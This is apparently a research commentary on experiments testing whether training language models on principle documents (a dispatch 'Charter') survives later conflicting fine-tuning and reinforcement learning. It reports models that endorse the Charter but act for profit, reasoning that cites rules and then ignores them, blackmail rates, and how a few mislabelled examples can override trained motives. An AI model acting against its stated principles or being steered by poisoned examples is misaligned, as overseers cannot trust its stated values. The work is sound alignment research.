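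The reverse pairing gave a less one-sided result. After Coin documents, 164 examples favouring the Charter cut the share of cheapest-crew choices from 92% to 46%. The paper describes the preference as reversed in both directions, but the model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's, by 46% to 38%. The control model chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same examples, so the Coin documents kept much of their influence.

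### Why 164 examples were enough

A likely reason is that only the profit motive fits all the training examples. The Charter fits 8,028 of them and fails on the other 164. A model that already follows the Charter gets the ambiguous voyages right, so most of its remaining error comes from those 164. In Qiu and colleagues' calculation for shortcuts, a few hard cases similarly produce a large part of the training signal.

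This can't be the whole explanation. In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. The documents lost most of their influence in that run, although we might expect them to determine which motive the model learned when neither fitted all the examples.

The paper gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each example has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so the 164 examples total at least 49,000, which rules out 45,000. The 80,000 figure is plausible for one pass through the data, and 180,000 for both passes. Only the answers, about 2% of each example, counted towards the loss. At 80,000 tokens, that is roughly 1,600 tokens of conflicting answers per pass.

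The result is less strange than it looks when these numbers are compared with the 190 million tokens of documents. The peak learning rate was ten times higher in task fine-tuning than in midtraining, although fine-tuning trained only small added adapters. The documents also covered the dispatch world in general, while the examples taught the exact task in the test.

More documents hardly helped. After the 164 profit examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 15% of the time with 20 million tokens of Charter documents, 13% with 190 million and 17% with 1 billion. (The run with 20 million used a slightly different recipe.) Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model from Google, fell from 75% to 5%.

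Li and colleagues' method held up somewhat better in a similar test. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with ones that broke the principles in the documents. With 2% bad examples, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. The documents kept the rate lower but did not make the increase smaller. At 20% bad examples, the midtrained model's rate reached 67%, the same as before any alignment training.

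Li and colleagues reported a much flatter curve for Qwen2.5, but their curve starts at about 50% with no bad examples, while the same paper elsewhere gives 5% for that condition. The released model and the new training runs both support the lower figure, which leaves far more room for bad examples to raise it.

### Endorsing the Charter and following it

The 164 profit examples changed the model's actions much more than its statements. The team compared two versions of GLM-4.5-Air trained on Charter documents, one with only ambiguous examples and one with the profit examples included. They quizzed both versions on the Charter's rules, asked them to explain how they would choose a crew, and gave them everyday conflicts between rules and profit, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier when a fairness policy put another supplier next in line.

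The two versions gave very similar answers, and both endorsed following rules over making money at about the same rate. But when they had to assign crews, the first followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second 13%. The second also followed the Charter less often as the Charter's crew became more expensive, while the first hardly changed.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between what models say and what they do: models that gave better answers to open questions about the constitution also blackmailed less. The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Kutasov and colleagues mainly varied the documents and followed them with similar general conversations, so better documents could improve both answers and actions. The dispatch experiment used the same documents and varied only the later task examples. An interview may therefore show how well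 the documents worked but not how later training changed the model's behaviour.

Even at Anthropic, a gap remained between knowing a principle and adopting it. Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers also hope that principles will cover situations for which they have no examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the Charter's seven rules for choosing crews out of the task examples but included them in the documents. The two rules were the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had deferred a voyage. All the task examples now clearly followed the Charter.

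Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. The documents helped with the two rules that were not demonstrated, raising GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% and Gemma-3-27B's from 26% to 37%, but both models still made many wrong choices.

Some of the benefit came from examples inside the documents. About half of the Charter documents worked through a specific case, much as a task example would. Replacing the cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions reduced the benefit in both models.

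The team also removed the worked cases for every rule from Gemma-3-12B's documents, leaving only descriptions, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous examples. The usual documents raised its rate of following the Charter from 22% to 65%, but the descriptions alone raised it only to 37%. So "principles first" partly means showing the model some examples earlier, in a different format.

A second experiment used an invented programming language called Python 4. The documents described all its rules, but the coding examples demonstrated only four of the eight that the team tested. During fine-tuning, models used the four demonstrated rules more often and the other four less often. They still got better at coding overall, because they found ways to solve problems without the undemonstrated rules. A developer who checked only whether the programs worked could have concluded that the models had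 learned all eight.

### Reinforcement learning after the documents

The documents had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the task examples. For this test, Baines and colleagues trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on documents, then added the resulting weight changes to Google's finished assistant model. The rewards came only from ambiguous voyages, so training never rewarded the model for choosing profit over the Charter.

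After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model with Charter documents followed the Charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the control. (The paper's text reports a 34-point gain, but its full results support 20.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only about eight points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason before answering, the documents gave a moderate advantage at first, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning.

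The model's reasoning showed that it still remembered the documents. It often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Anthropic's documents kept their influence through reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rewards supported the same principles. OpenAI trained a model on documents about AI behaving well or badly, then on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The documents' effects mostly faded, except on questions closely related to their content. These results suggest that principles last better when later rewards reinforce them, though the experiments also differ in their models, documents and tests.

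Leading developers may get better results than the dispatch experiments did. Baines and colleagues based their methods on published work and expect large laboratories to have more effective methods. The team also used a simple task and trained only one model for most conditions.

### Easy and hard cases in the same training set

The ambiguous voyages are easy cases because both motives lead to the same answer, while the conflicting ones are hard cases. If the developer wants the clerk to maximise profit, the Charter motive behaves like a shortcut, because the model acquires it early and it leads to the right answer on 98% of the task examples.

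Just 164 hard cases removed most of that motive's effect on the model's choices, even in a model with 110 billion weights. This counts against strong entrenchment, the idea that an early motive is difficult to correct. But it also means that a small number of mislabelled examples could just as easily override an early motive that a developer wants to keep.

But the conflicting voyages were in the same fine-tuning set as the ambiguous ones. No model trained on thousands of ambiguous voyages before it saw its first conflicting one, so the experiment doesn't show whether starting with ambiguous cases makes a motive harder to correct later. A direct test would change only the position of the 164 conflicting examples in the training sequence. It would also have to account for the learning rate, because these examples fill only about ten of the 512 training steps and the rate fell to a tenth of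 its peak by the end.

The experiments also don't test whether the principles have to come before the examples. In one variation, the team added the documents after 90% of the instruction tuning, but still before the dispatch examples. To find out whether the order matters, the team could train a model on the ambiguous voyages first and the Charter documents second, then compare it with a model trained in the usual order on the same data and at the same learning rate.
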